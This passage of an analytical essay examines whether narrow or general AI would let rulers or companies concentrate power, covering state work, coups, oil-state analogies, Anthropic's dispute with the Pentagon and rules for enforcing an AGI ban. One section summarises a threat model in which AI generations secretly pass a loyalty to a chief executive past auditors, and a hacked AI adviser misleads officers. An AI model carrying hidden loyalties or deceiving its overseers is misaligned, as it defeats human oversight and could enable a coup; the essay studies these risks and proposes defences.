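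*Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) argues the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A state can threaten a disobedient official with prison, but it can't punish an AI agent or rely on its loyalty. AI could also leave many citizens unemployed and angry. Most of this argument is about AI that acts on its own, and the loyalty problem doesn't arise with a tool like face matching. But Veitch's warning about hacking applies to narrow systems too. In 2021 a group called the Belarusian Cyber-Partisans broke into government databases and obtained police officers' personal details and recordings of tapped phone calls. The government survived, but its officers learned that the records could be used against them.

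In a 2008 post on Econlib, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would appear within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. For a regime to have a 50% chance of lasting that long, its yearly risk of collapse would have to be about 0.07%, roughly one-fiftieth of the recent rate. A world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer countries for its future leaders to envy, which would remove two of the dangers. But with only narrow AI, it would still need about 30 generations of leaders and officials to keep choosing to run it the same way.

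## The human work that only general AI could replace

Most of the people who keep a state running do work such as issuing permits, mending pumps, hearing court cases, planning budgets and growing food. A ruler with the best narrow AI for surveillance, weapons, trading and propaganda would still need them for this work, and they could refuse to do it.

### The rest of a state's work

| Work | What narrow systems can do | What they leave to people | Could a set of them run it? |
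| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Administration | Read forms, check payments, flag odd tax returns | Cases no rule covers, quarrels between offices | Mostly, where cases are routine |
| Engineering and repair | Predict which pump will fail, inspect welds | Finding the cause and fixing it in a flooded basement | Only in purpose-built places |
| Law | Search past rulings, fill in standard contracts | Writing new laws, weighing a witness's word | Only simple fines and claims |
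| Military command | Plan routes, identify targets | Deciding whether an alarm is real, changing a failed plan | Only a single, well-defined mission |
| Strategy | Win games with fixed rules | Choosing allies, aims and concessions | Hardly at all |
| Research | Predict protein shapes, search for new materials | Choosing questions, building equipment, noticing the unexpected | Only single steps |
| Ordinary taxed labour | Sort parcels, drive known routes, milk cows | Nursing, building, cooking, most repairs | Some industries |

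Engineers can train a narrow system for a task that comes up often and has a clear measure of success. Suppose a government office handles a million cases a year, of 1,000 different kinds. The most common kind comes up twice as often as the second, three times as often as the third, and so on, which is roughly the pattern of word frequencies in a book. With one narrow system per kind, systems for the ten most common kinds would handle 39% of the cases, the top hundred 69%, and the top five hundred 91%. The rarest kind comes up only about 134 times a year, which may be too few examples to learn from. Somebody would also have to connect the systems, update them when the law changes, and notice when a case doesn't belong to any known kind.

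Emergencies are harder still for narrow AI, because there may be no earlier examples to learn from. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, Soviet engineers sent robots to clear radioactive debris from the roof. The robots broke down, so more than 3,000 men did much of the work by hand, in shifts of a minute or two. Modern robots would do better, but the next disaster may damage them in some other way.

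Command also depends on rare decisions. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. That required thinking about why a country would start a nuclear war, which is not part of detecting missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and raises the question of whether military AI could allow the same kind of disobedience. It suggests that each country might be safer if it insisted that its enemies keep people in command. But a ruler worried about his own generals might prefer machines that act on every alarm and obey every order.

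### Officials who use their judgement

Officials usually have some freedom to decide how a rule applies. A traffic officer can ignore a car that rolls slowly past a stop sign at an empty junction. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) notes that Tesla's self-driving software had learned from human drivers to roll past stop signs, and that the American road safety regulator made the company recall it in 2022. Once a machine records every small offence, the state can punish all of them, including offences that lawmakers expected officers to overlook.

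Bullock and his co-authors think narrow AI should decide by itself only when a decision is clear, repeatable and fairly simple. For anything harder, it should gather information and leave the decision to an official. General AI could do the official's whole job. They call such systems "artificial bureaucrats" and give the example of a policy analyst. An AI could divide the analyst's work among copies of itself, with one reading regulations, another checking court cases and a third contacting outsiders for data.

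General AI could spread what scholars call system-level bureaucracy, in which software makes the decisions and few or no officials deal with the public. Unless designers share out control of the software, a very small number of people will control those decisions. Today a minister who wants a cruel policy needs thousands of officials to apply it, and some will delay, make exceptions or tell a journalist. If software did their work, the minister would only have to change an instruction.

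The advantages could be large too. The US tax agency has a program that starts audits of people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers. The program selects them because their tax returns are simple enough to check with fixed rules, and Bullock and colleagues linked this to the high audit rate among Black single mothers. A more general system could take account of unusual circumstances and handle the complicated returns of the rich. Without one, a ruler can use simple automation most effectively against ordinary people, but still needs a team of skilled investigators to pursue a wealthy rival who owns forty companies.

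Even a correct alert can achieve nothing if the office isn't organised to use it. Bullock et al. describe a trial in which a program identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. The tax department still responded late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for handling the alerts.

However, a ruler who is willing to accept bad decisions doesn't need software with good judgement. In Xinjiang, officers investigated people selected by simple if-then rules, which removed some of the officers' discretion without general AI. Crude rules can be enough for deciding whom to punish, but they are much less useful for keeping hospitals open or a currency stable, where mistakes harm the government itself.

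### How much work AI does in 2026

General-purpose language models could attempt most of the 1,000 kinds of case in the example, but people would still have to do or check much of the work.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that staff at their research institute, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. AI had failed every task when a colleague tried to automate his own job earlier, so progress has been fast. But the score measures how much of the marking scheme the models satisfied, and an employer would still need someone who could find and fix what they got wrong or left out.

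Companies may already need fewer junior staff. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) uses 34.8 million American job advertisements and records of how much people used AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. It measures each company's exposure to agents by how closely its share price followed their weekly use. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months, and 3.20% lower over nine. The fall was concentrated in non-senior jobs, with no statistically significant fall in senior ones. General use of AI had no clear effect after accounting for agents, which suggests that autonomy matters more to employers than access to a chatbot.

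Job advertisements aren't the same as jobs, and a share price can follow AI use for other reasons. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) used surveys of workers and described AI use at work as "widespread but shallow". If governments follow companies, they will need fewer clerks well before they can do without department heads. Senior officials are fewer and easier to pay well, but each can do more damage by leaving.

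### A workforce loyal to one person

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, assumes much stronger AI systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and can control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. If such systems used computing power as efficiently as a human brain, a company might be able to run millions or even billions of copies by 2030, working day and night.

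The three researchers identified three things that would make a coup much easier, one of which is a workforce that obeys a single person. A president who wants to shut down parliament today needs soldiers to surround it and officials to keep working the next morning. If machines did both jobs and obeyed only the president, nobody else would have to agree. Strikes would achieve little, because machines could replace the strikers. The president could eventually replace even the people who had helped him take power.

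The researchers didn't expect AI to be this obedient by default, since lawmakers and the public would want it to follow the law. But the head of state is often the army's formal commander and could reasonably ask for machines that follow his orders. In one of their scenarios, an army facing a foreign threat rushes to buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has settled what the robots should do when the two conflict, so some carry out illegal orders.

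A better rule would be hard to write. If the president and the supreme court disagree about what is legal, robots that always obey the president can help with a coup, and robots that always obey the court give the judges an army. Robots that decide for themselves may choose wrongly in the middle of a war. Human soldiers face the same problem, but thousands of them decide separately, and no single instruction changes all their minds.

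### Loyalties that AI passes to its successors

A machine could also appear to serve an institution while secretly serving someone else. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the likeliest person to arrange this:

1. The chief executive replaces the company's engineers with AI that follows his orders.
2. He tells it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him.
3. Each generation hides the same loyalty in the one after it.
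4. The army buys weapons that run on the company's AI, and its inspectors find nothing wrong.
5. The chief executive gives the order.

Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aim until they get a chance to act on it. In 2025 this deception was still basic and easy to detect, and building it into a major model would have taken a lot of technical work that colleagues could notice. The plan therefore depends on AI doing most of the company's research.

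AI companies are automating more of their own research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic's model Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". OpenAI says it has met its goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and it wants a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. As a result, fewer people may be in a position to notice a secret loyalty, though none of this is evidence that one exists.

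Suppose auditors have a 20% chance of finding the hidden loyalty in each generation. If these chances are independent, the loyalty has a 33% chance of surviving five generations. But a method of hiding it that defeats the auditors' tests once may defeat them every time, which would raise that chance to close to 80%. Auditors might also use weaker AI than the company they inspect, or AI that the company has compromised. Forethought doesn't assume that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding one, because detection should improve too.

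Human plotters risk betrayal by everyone they recruit, but a chief executive whose machines do all the work has nobody to recruit.

### Exclusive access to the best AI

Advanced AI would be less dangerous if everyone had it, since the police, courts, companies and rival politicians could use it to defend themselves. The three researchers worry that a few people will have much better AI than everyone else. Training costs are rising, so fewer companies can afford to compete. Once AI speeds up its own improvement, the leading company could be far ahead within months. A government might also merge the leading projects for security reasons. Inside each company, bosses could restrict the strongest models to themselves and a few others, especially if they no longer employed human researchers.

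Someone with exclusive access to a general AI could ask it for a plan to win elections, weaken the courts or exploit a gap in the constitution. They could also use it to break into the army's machines, turning some off and taking command of the rest. With enough robots and factories, they could build a new army in secret. Building an army today takes thousands of people, some of whom would reveal the plan.

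In another of Forethought's scenarios, which needs no robot soldiers, most officers have come to rely on the same AI adviser. A few plotters hack it so that it tells every officer at once that the coup has wide support and has already succeeded. If Singh is right that officers join the side they expect to win, this message would work as a broadcast from a captured radio station once did, but the adviser would also answer each officer's doubts privately and convincingly.

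### Which steps need general AI

| Step | What it requires | Could a narrow system do it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Armed machines obey one person | Reliable weapons, with command codes that person controls | Yes for attacking people and blocking roads, but hardly for holding buildings |
| A supplier hides a loyalty in the weapons | Code that reacts to a secret signal | Yes, if a programmer writes it and inspectors miss it |
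| Each generation of AI passes the loyalty on | AI that designs, trains and tests other AI | No |
| Plotters hack many weapons at once | Finding flaws in varied software before anyone repairs them | Possibly |
| An AI adviser misleads the officers | Conversation on almost any military subject | No, but a language model below human level might be enough |
| A company secretly builds an army | Research, construction and manufacturing without human staff | No |
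| The new ruler replaces his supporters | Nearly all the work of a state | No |

Hacking is hard to classify. Finding a way into a computer is a single kind of task with a clear measure of success, so engineers might train a narrow system to do it very well. But an attack on a whole army would probably also require knowledge of how its units communicate, what its officers do when a system fails and which machines matter most.

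The first row is the most worrying for anyone who thinks a ban on general AI would be enough. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening. A plotter might therefore need only a small part of the army's drones and a way to confuse everyone else. But the plotter would still need officials to keep the government running the next day.

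Several of the report's proposed defences would work just as well against weapons that use narrow AI. Governments could buy from several suppliers, require more than one official to approve orders to large groups of machines, and fit an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI. The report also raises the idea of forbidding fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising. A ruler could try to remove these rules, but he would have to do it before he had the machines to protect him.

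### Companies that outgrow the economy

Even without planning a coup, a company could become too powerful for a government to control. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that a company staffed mainly by AI could outcompete businesses that depend on people in almost any industry. Its AI workers would never strike, and regulators might take months to understand decisions that the company made in minutes. Outsiders might not notice the change at first, because better software can make AI much more capable without a new data centre.

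Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, described a similar company or group of companies as an "AI black hole". In this scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign competitors give AI companies their own, looser rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics, and become partners of the security services. They could then punish a country by cutting off AI that its economy can't run without, with effects much like those of a national strike. Carvalho called the scenario a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, and thought competition policy could help prevent it. The scenario also requires that rivals can't cheaply copy the leading models.

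If the rest of the world grows by 3% a year, a company that starts with 0.6% of world output and grows by 20% a year would take about 33 years to produce as much as everyone else combined. If it doubled every year, it would take less than eight. Very few large companies have kept up even 20% growth for decades, partly because they run out of customers, managers or things they are good at.

The size of its market limits how much a company can earn from a narrow AI system. The best trading program can't earn more than other investors are willing to lose, and the best route planner can't earn more than people spend on transport. The owner can buy a company in a different industry, but then needs people who understand that industry. General AI could learn the new industry by itself, so the company's size would no longer depend on how many skilled managers it could find.

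### When a state no longer needs its people

Power could also concentrate slowly, without anybody trying to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that people influence governments and companies openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because governments and companies need their work. The second influence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

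States that needed taxes, soldiers and skilled workers had reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and his co-authors think that dictatorships in South Korea and Taiwan, which had to educate their people, helped create the conditions for democracy about two generations later. If AI does most of the work, the state will get most of its revenue from AI companies and benefit much less from educating people. If AI also replaces police and soldiers, the state has less reason to fear angering their families. AI that drafts and interprets laws could make the legal system too complicated for people to use without more AI.

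Each step in replacing people with AI can look sensible. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to competitors that use AI, and a country that keeps human soldiers may fear losing a war. Elections might continue, and people might even be richer, while their votes mattered less and less. Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI would make up for lost wages, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

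This argument depends on AI being able to do a wide range of work. Kulveit and colleagues pointed out that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to work that the machines couldn't do. AI might leave no such work for them. In their paper's model, wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before machines can do everything. So workers who do the last few tasks that machines can't may have more bargaining power for a while, which would help them resist a ruler.

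In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objected that such scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down, in which people notice what is happening to them, form movements and change policy. He also thought that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. Industrialisation gives his view some support because, as Carvalho noted, it caused so much unrest that rich countries built welfare states to head off socialist revolutions.

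The factory workers who won those reforms could also stop the factories. Jedlička's objection is strong if people resist while governments still need them. It gets weaker the longer they wait, and each stage of automation may look too small to be worth a general strike.

### How much automation is enough?

Aguirre makes a ban on general AI the first step against concentrated power because he thinks such AI can directly replace both individuals and groups. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argued that it will therefore concentrate power in whichever company or government controls it, or in the AI itself if nobody does. The table of coup steps largely supports him. General AI could replace a whole police department, including people who might have objected to face matching, whereas a face matcher replaces someone who compares photographs.

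But a ruler may not need to replace everybody. Aguirre himself expected huge job losses even without general AI, though AI would take over far fewer whole jobs. He also warned that powerful tools could combine high capability with high loyalty to whoever had them. Suppose 5% of people in every occupation would keep working whatever the ruler did. A power company with 10,000 engineers would then have 500 he could rely on. If it needs 5,000 to keep the lights on, a strike by the others will cause blackouts. If automation means it needs only 500, the strike will fail, even though machines still can't do the whole job.

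By this reasoning, the ruler is safe from strikes once he has automated 95% of the necessary work, but he has to do this in every essential occupation. If he does it for power engineers, train drivers and tax collectors but not for water pump repairers, the repairers can still bring a city to a halt. Narrow AI is bad at such varied physical work, and repair crews also made up most of the remaining staff in the drone example. He could train loyal replacements, but that usually takes years. A general-purpose language model that talked untrained supporters through each repair might shorten this a great deal, just as guidance software let soldiers learn to use a drone in an afternoon.

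Rulers who live on oil revenue offer some evidence of what happens when a state needs most of its people less. They can keep taxes low, which gives fewer people a reason to demand a say in how the money is spent, and they can pay the army and other powerful groups to stay loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI models, warns that governments living on AI revenue would similarly lose their incentive to look after citizens. It says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Saudi government has used oil money to buy support. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, it announced about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, jobs and pay, which benefited citizens a good deal but did not give them the power to remove the king.

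Researchers disagree about how much oil itself helps dictators. Michael Ross concluded in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015) that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that relying more on oil didn't make them less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one. This suggests that AI revenue would be more dangerous in a country where the ruler already faces few checks.

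AI may also be a less convenient source of money than oil. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models European countries that tax wages more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation increased output by 12%, but the government's deficit rose because more income went to lightly taxed owners while public services had to grow with demand. If foreigners owned the new machines, even more of the income escaped tax. A dictator could raise taxes on the machines or seize them, but only if they were in his country and he could keep them running.

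Oil states also show how much power the last few necessary workers can have. In late 1978 about 37,000 Iranian oil workers, roughly one in a thousand of the population, went on strike and cut production from about six million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. Their strike helped bring down the Shah a few months later. When much of Venezuela's state oil company went on strike in December 2002, Hugo Chávez fired about 18,000 of its employees and brought in others. Production never fully recovered, but he stayed in power until he died ten years later.

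Chávez survived that strike without AI because he found enough people to do the work, though they did it badly. Some Gulf rulers have also reduced their dependence on citizens by relying on foreign workers. In Qatar, more than nine in ten workers are foreigners, whom the government can deport if they cause trouble. Partial automation could give other rulers similar options by reducing the number of workers who could strike and making their replacements easier to train. Under a ban on general AI, rulers would still need many people, but those people might not be willing to refuse to cooperate.

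## Which of these systems a ban would reach

Most of the tools that let a ruler rely on fewer people would stay legal under an AGI ban, which applies only to systems that are at once general, autonomous and highly capable. A rule that allowed only narrow AI would forbid more of these tools, because some of them now use general-purpose language models.

### The tools sorted by generality

| Tool | What it needs | AGI ban | Narrow-only rule |
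| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linked databases and if-then alerts | Ordinary software | Legal | Legal |
| Face matching and phone tracking | Narrow systems | Legal | Legal |
| Drone navigation, target recognition and guidance | Narrow systems | Legal | Legal |
| Trading, pricing and payment monitoring | Narrow systems | Legal | Legal |
| Ranking posts | Narrow systems | Legal | Legal |
| Censoring posts | Word lists and narrow systems, or a language model | Legal | Legal without the language model |
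| Reading conversations for disloyalty | A general language model, to do it well | Legal | Illegal |
| Persuasive dialogue | A general language model | Legal | Illegal |
| Strategic advice | A general language model | Legal while people decide and act | Illegal |
| Doing most of a ministry's work unaided | General AI | Illegal | Illegal |

Police in Xinjiang could keep nearly all of their surveillance system under either rule. An army could also keep drones that choose their own targets, because a drone that can only find and hit vehicles is autonomous but not general.

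The two rules differ most over work with language. Suppose 50 million adults each say or write 5,000 words a day on their phones. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours reads 120,000 words, so a ministry would need about 2.1 million people reading every day to cover everything. At $1 per million tokens, a language model could read it all for about $335,000 a day, or $122 million a year, though officers would still have to deal with the false alarms.

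Under a narrow-only rule, the ministry could train a small program only to flag hostile messages. Such programs are cheap and existed long before ChatGPT. They detect phrases similar to their training examples, but often miss jokes, hints and remarks that depend on an earlier conversation. The rule would limit a propagandist more, because a program with a stock of prepared arguments can't answer an objection that nobody expected.

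The best language models would be the hardest to classify under an AGI ban. Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, can answer questions, but with access to other software it can also carry out tasks without continuous direction. A ministry can legally use it to summarise files, but the same model may count as a forbidden system if the ministry lets it open cases, freeze accounts and send out officers by itself. Regulators would have to check what the ministry had connected it to.

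### Composites, copies and old models

A ministry could get round a ban by combining narrow systems. Aguirre allows such composites under human control, and in *Keep the Future Human* he cited earlier designs for them, including Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services". Composites may take more engineering than one giant network, but he argued that limits on computing power would make them the practical choice. An AGI ban would therefore encourage engineers, including those at security ministries, to build them.

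One program might turn phone calls into text, a second translate the text, a third flag hostile remarks, a fourth find each speaker's address, and a fifth rank the speakers for a police visit. Together they would do much of a secret police analyst's job. But if each program is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 77% of the time. It also can't handle kinds of cases its designers didn't plan for.

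This composite of five programs would be legal under an AGI ban if an officer approved every visit. The ministry could later replace the officer with a line of code that approves everyone above a certain score, without changing any of the programs. An officer who approves a name every 20 seconds, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender, falls somewhere between human and automatic approval. Inspectors would have to watch the office at work to learn which of these was happening.

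The ministry could also train a specialised model on a general model's outputs, a method called distillation:

1. Officials collect a million messages.
2. They ask a general model to label each one as loyal or disloyal. With 100 tokens per message, this costs about $100.
3. Engineers train a small model to reproduce the labels.
4. The ministry deletes the general model and keeps the small one.

The small model does one task, so it passes both rules. Aguirre noted that companies already distil large models into smaller, more specialised ones because they are cheaper to run. A copy made this way reproduces the large model's mistakes. A "disloyal" label is only the general model's prediction, and the ministry still has no reliable list of secret opponents to check it against. Persuasion is harder to distil into a narrow system, because a model that can argue with anybody about anything is already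 fairly general.

The simplest way around a narrow-only rule would be to use general models released before the ban. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy and usually remove its safety measures. Aguirre quoted the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation, with further tuning, could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth. A government could probably also keep finding new uses for old models for a long time.

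Limits on computing power meant to prevent superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may not stop a government from using AI to read every message in a fairly large country. The example above requires a model to read about 3.9 million tokens a second. A model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion operations per token, so it would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, less than 1% of Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰.

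### Exemptions for armies and intelligence services

*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act doesn't cover systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore doesn't apply to an army's targeting software, or to a language model that an intelligence service uses to read messages, even if a private company supplies it. The Act does cover the police, but a government that wants to avoid the rules could give the work to its intelligence service or describe protesters as a threat to national security.

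Prominent proposals to ban superintelligence are stricter about this. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition, with no exception for governments, until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would bind governments and require them to move large clusters of AI chips to places where inspectors can monitor the chips. Aguirre also opposes a government race to AGI and wants the United States to fund an "Apollo project" for secure and controllable AI instead.

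But the *Statement* is only one sentence long, and officials usually add exceptions when they turn a principle into law. A ban on AGI that exempted armies would leave the most dangerous systems to the people who already have the most weapons. Even without an exemption, all three proposals would still let governments use facial recognition and most autonomous weapons.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

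Anthropic tried to limit by contract how the US military could use its AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

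In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out both sides' positions. Anthropic believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human control. The company had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

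On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use an emergency production law to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later noted that the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Within hours Anthropic's rival OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

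Hegseth issued the label under two laws, so Anthropic had to go to two courts. On 27 August Lin struck down the label issued under the narrower law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had no good reason to think it would sabotage its own model. She also blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose a different supplier.

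On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. That label relied on a 2018 law about the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it stops working. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic's motives didn't matter because the law defines the risk by what a company does. Anthropic said it couldn't switch Claude off remotely, but the majority replied that it still shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted the majority's concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down during a military operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed because she thought the law was about deliberate, deceptive interference, not a supplier openly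 enforcing its contract.

The rulings are compatible on the two laws, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with how Lin applied the narrower one. Together, they let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it, but block the wider boycott. They conflict on why the government acted. Lin found that it was retaliating against Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, notes that Lin left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech.

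The Pentagon moved to other AI models while the courts were still deciding. Its chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that by early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, which had analysed intelligence data through a system called Maven. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a defence software company, said the change had no operational impact (Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), but Palantir sells software to the Pentagon, so he had a reason to play down any trouble. Constantin reported that a presidential memo in June had barred suppliers from disabling or changing a model that soldiers depend on unless the government approved.

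On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). They pointed out that only this court can review such labels under the 2018 law, so its ruling applies to every defence contractor in the country. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. The case was still open in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

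One supplier's refusal did little to limit the Pentagon, because other companies were willing to sell to it. About seven months after the deadline, the Pentagon was doing the same work with other general models. An AGI ban would probably have made little difference, since a model that helps analysts sort intelligence would still have been legal.

The Pentagon's side also has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over its lawful military uses. A chief executive who can decide which lawful operations an army may carry out has power that no voter gave him. Anthropic stated its limits openly, unlike the company in Forethought's scenario, which hides a loyalty in its models. But a private veto would still depend on who ran the company.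 If Congress wrote the same two limits into law, they would apply to every supplier, and elected politicians would be responsible for them.

### The power to enforce a ban

Enforcing a ban requires inspectors, who may themselves become too powerful. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably concentrate power. A government could refuse licences to companies that support the opposition, or secretly build a system it had forbidden to everyone else.

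The Anthropic dispute gives this objection some support. If Lin was right about its motives, the government used a law against sabotage to punish a critic, and it could use a licensing law just as easily. Anthropic warned in its request for a rehearing that the appeals ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Governments can already cut off access to AI without a ban on AGI. In June the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access to them overnight.

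The intrusiveness of inspections depends on the rule. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching Aguirre's training limit of 10²⁷ operations would take about 79,000 chips running for a year. A data centre of that size uses about as much electricity as a large town, so it is hard to hide, and inspectors could count its chips without reading anyone's messages. A narrow-only rule would take more tools away from a ruler, but small general language models run on a laptop, so officials would have to search people's computers to enforce it fully. Those searches would give a ruler another excuse to spy on opponents, so this inspectorate could be much more dangerous than one that counts chips.

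Governments could split the power to enforce an AGI ban. Aguirre wants security features built into AI chips to help authorities control large amounts of computing power. If one office could switch off chips remotely, it could disable a rival's computers, so designers might require a court or several countries to approve shutdowns. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a partial model, since its inspectors check nuclear material but have no weapons or army. But the treaty behind many of those inspections recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. An AGI ban could create a similar inequality if it licensed a few government laboratories.

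Aguirre's main reply would be that AGI would concentrate far more power than a ban on it. This seems right if courts can overrule the inspectors and journalists can investigate them. It is less convincing where the ruler controls the courts and the press. Even there, though, an inspectorate would depend on people who could refuse orders or leak information, unlike a workforce of obedient machines.

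### Rules by use

A rule based on use forbids an action, such as tracking protesters by their faces, whatever software is used. Because most tools of repression are narrow, such rules could restrict many that an AGI ban would not.

The EU's AI Act bans some of these systems. Since February 2025 it has forbidden most live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned march is a minor offence, so the exceptions don't cover it. But police who compare photographs a few hours later can argue that the search isn't live and so falls outside the ban. A very large crowd marched in Budapest that June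 anyway, and the police said afterwards that they wouldn't penalise the participants.

Police can also ask someone else to do what a ban forbids. In 2019 San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that officers there had asked other police forces to run searches for them.

For weapons, a rule could limit how many machines one person can control. Suppose an army has 100,000 drones and nobody can launch more than 1,000 alone. A plot that needs 10,000 drones would need ten commanders. If each has a 20% chance of revealing the plot, and these chances are independent, the plot has only an 11% chance of staying secret. Without the limit, one commander could launch all the drones without telling anyone. The limit would work only if the plotters couldn't change it, so lawmakers would have to give control of the launch codes to an office outside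 the army.

The main weakness of rules on use, compared with a ban on building the tool, is that they leave the tool in place. Police can later turn it against protesters, as they did with Moscow's metro payment system. Violations are also hard to detect, because a search for a journalist looks much like a search for a kidnapper. Stricter rules could limit what the police possess as well as how they use it. If a law forbids them to keep footage for more than a week or to link tax records to camera data, a leader who wants to misuse the system must first get engineers to build something new, which takes time and creates a risk that one of them may tell a journalist.

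A dictator can ignore domestic rules. Other countries might still keep general AI from him, since only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. They would have much less success with face matching, which needs far less computing power, or with drone guidance that runs on a $100 computer.

Rules based on how a system is used are most valuable in countries where an elected leader still has to worry about courts and disobedient officers. A law against flying armed drones over protests wouldn't physically stop anyone, but it would give every officer the same clear reason to refuse an illegal order. Officers are more willing to refuse when they expect others to refuse too.

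## How much of the listed concentration risk survives a ban

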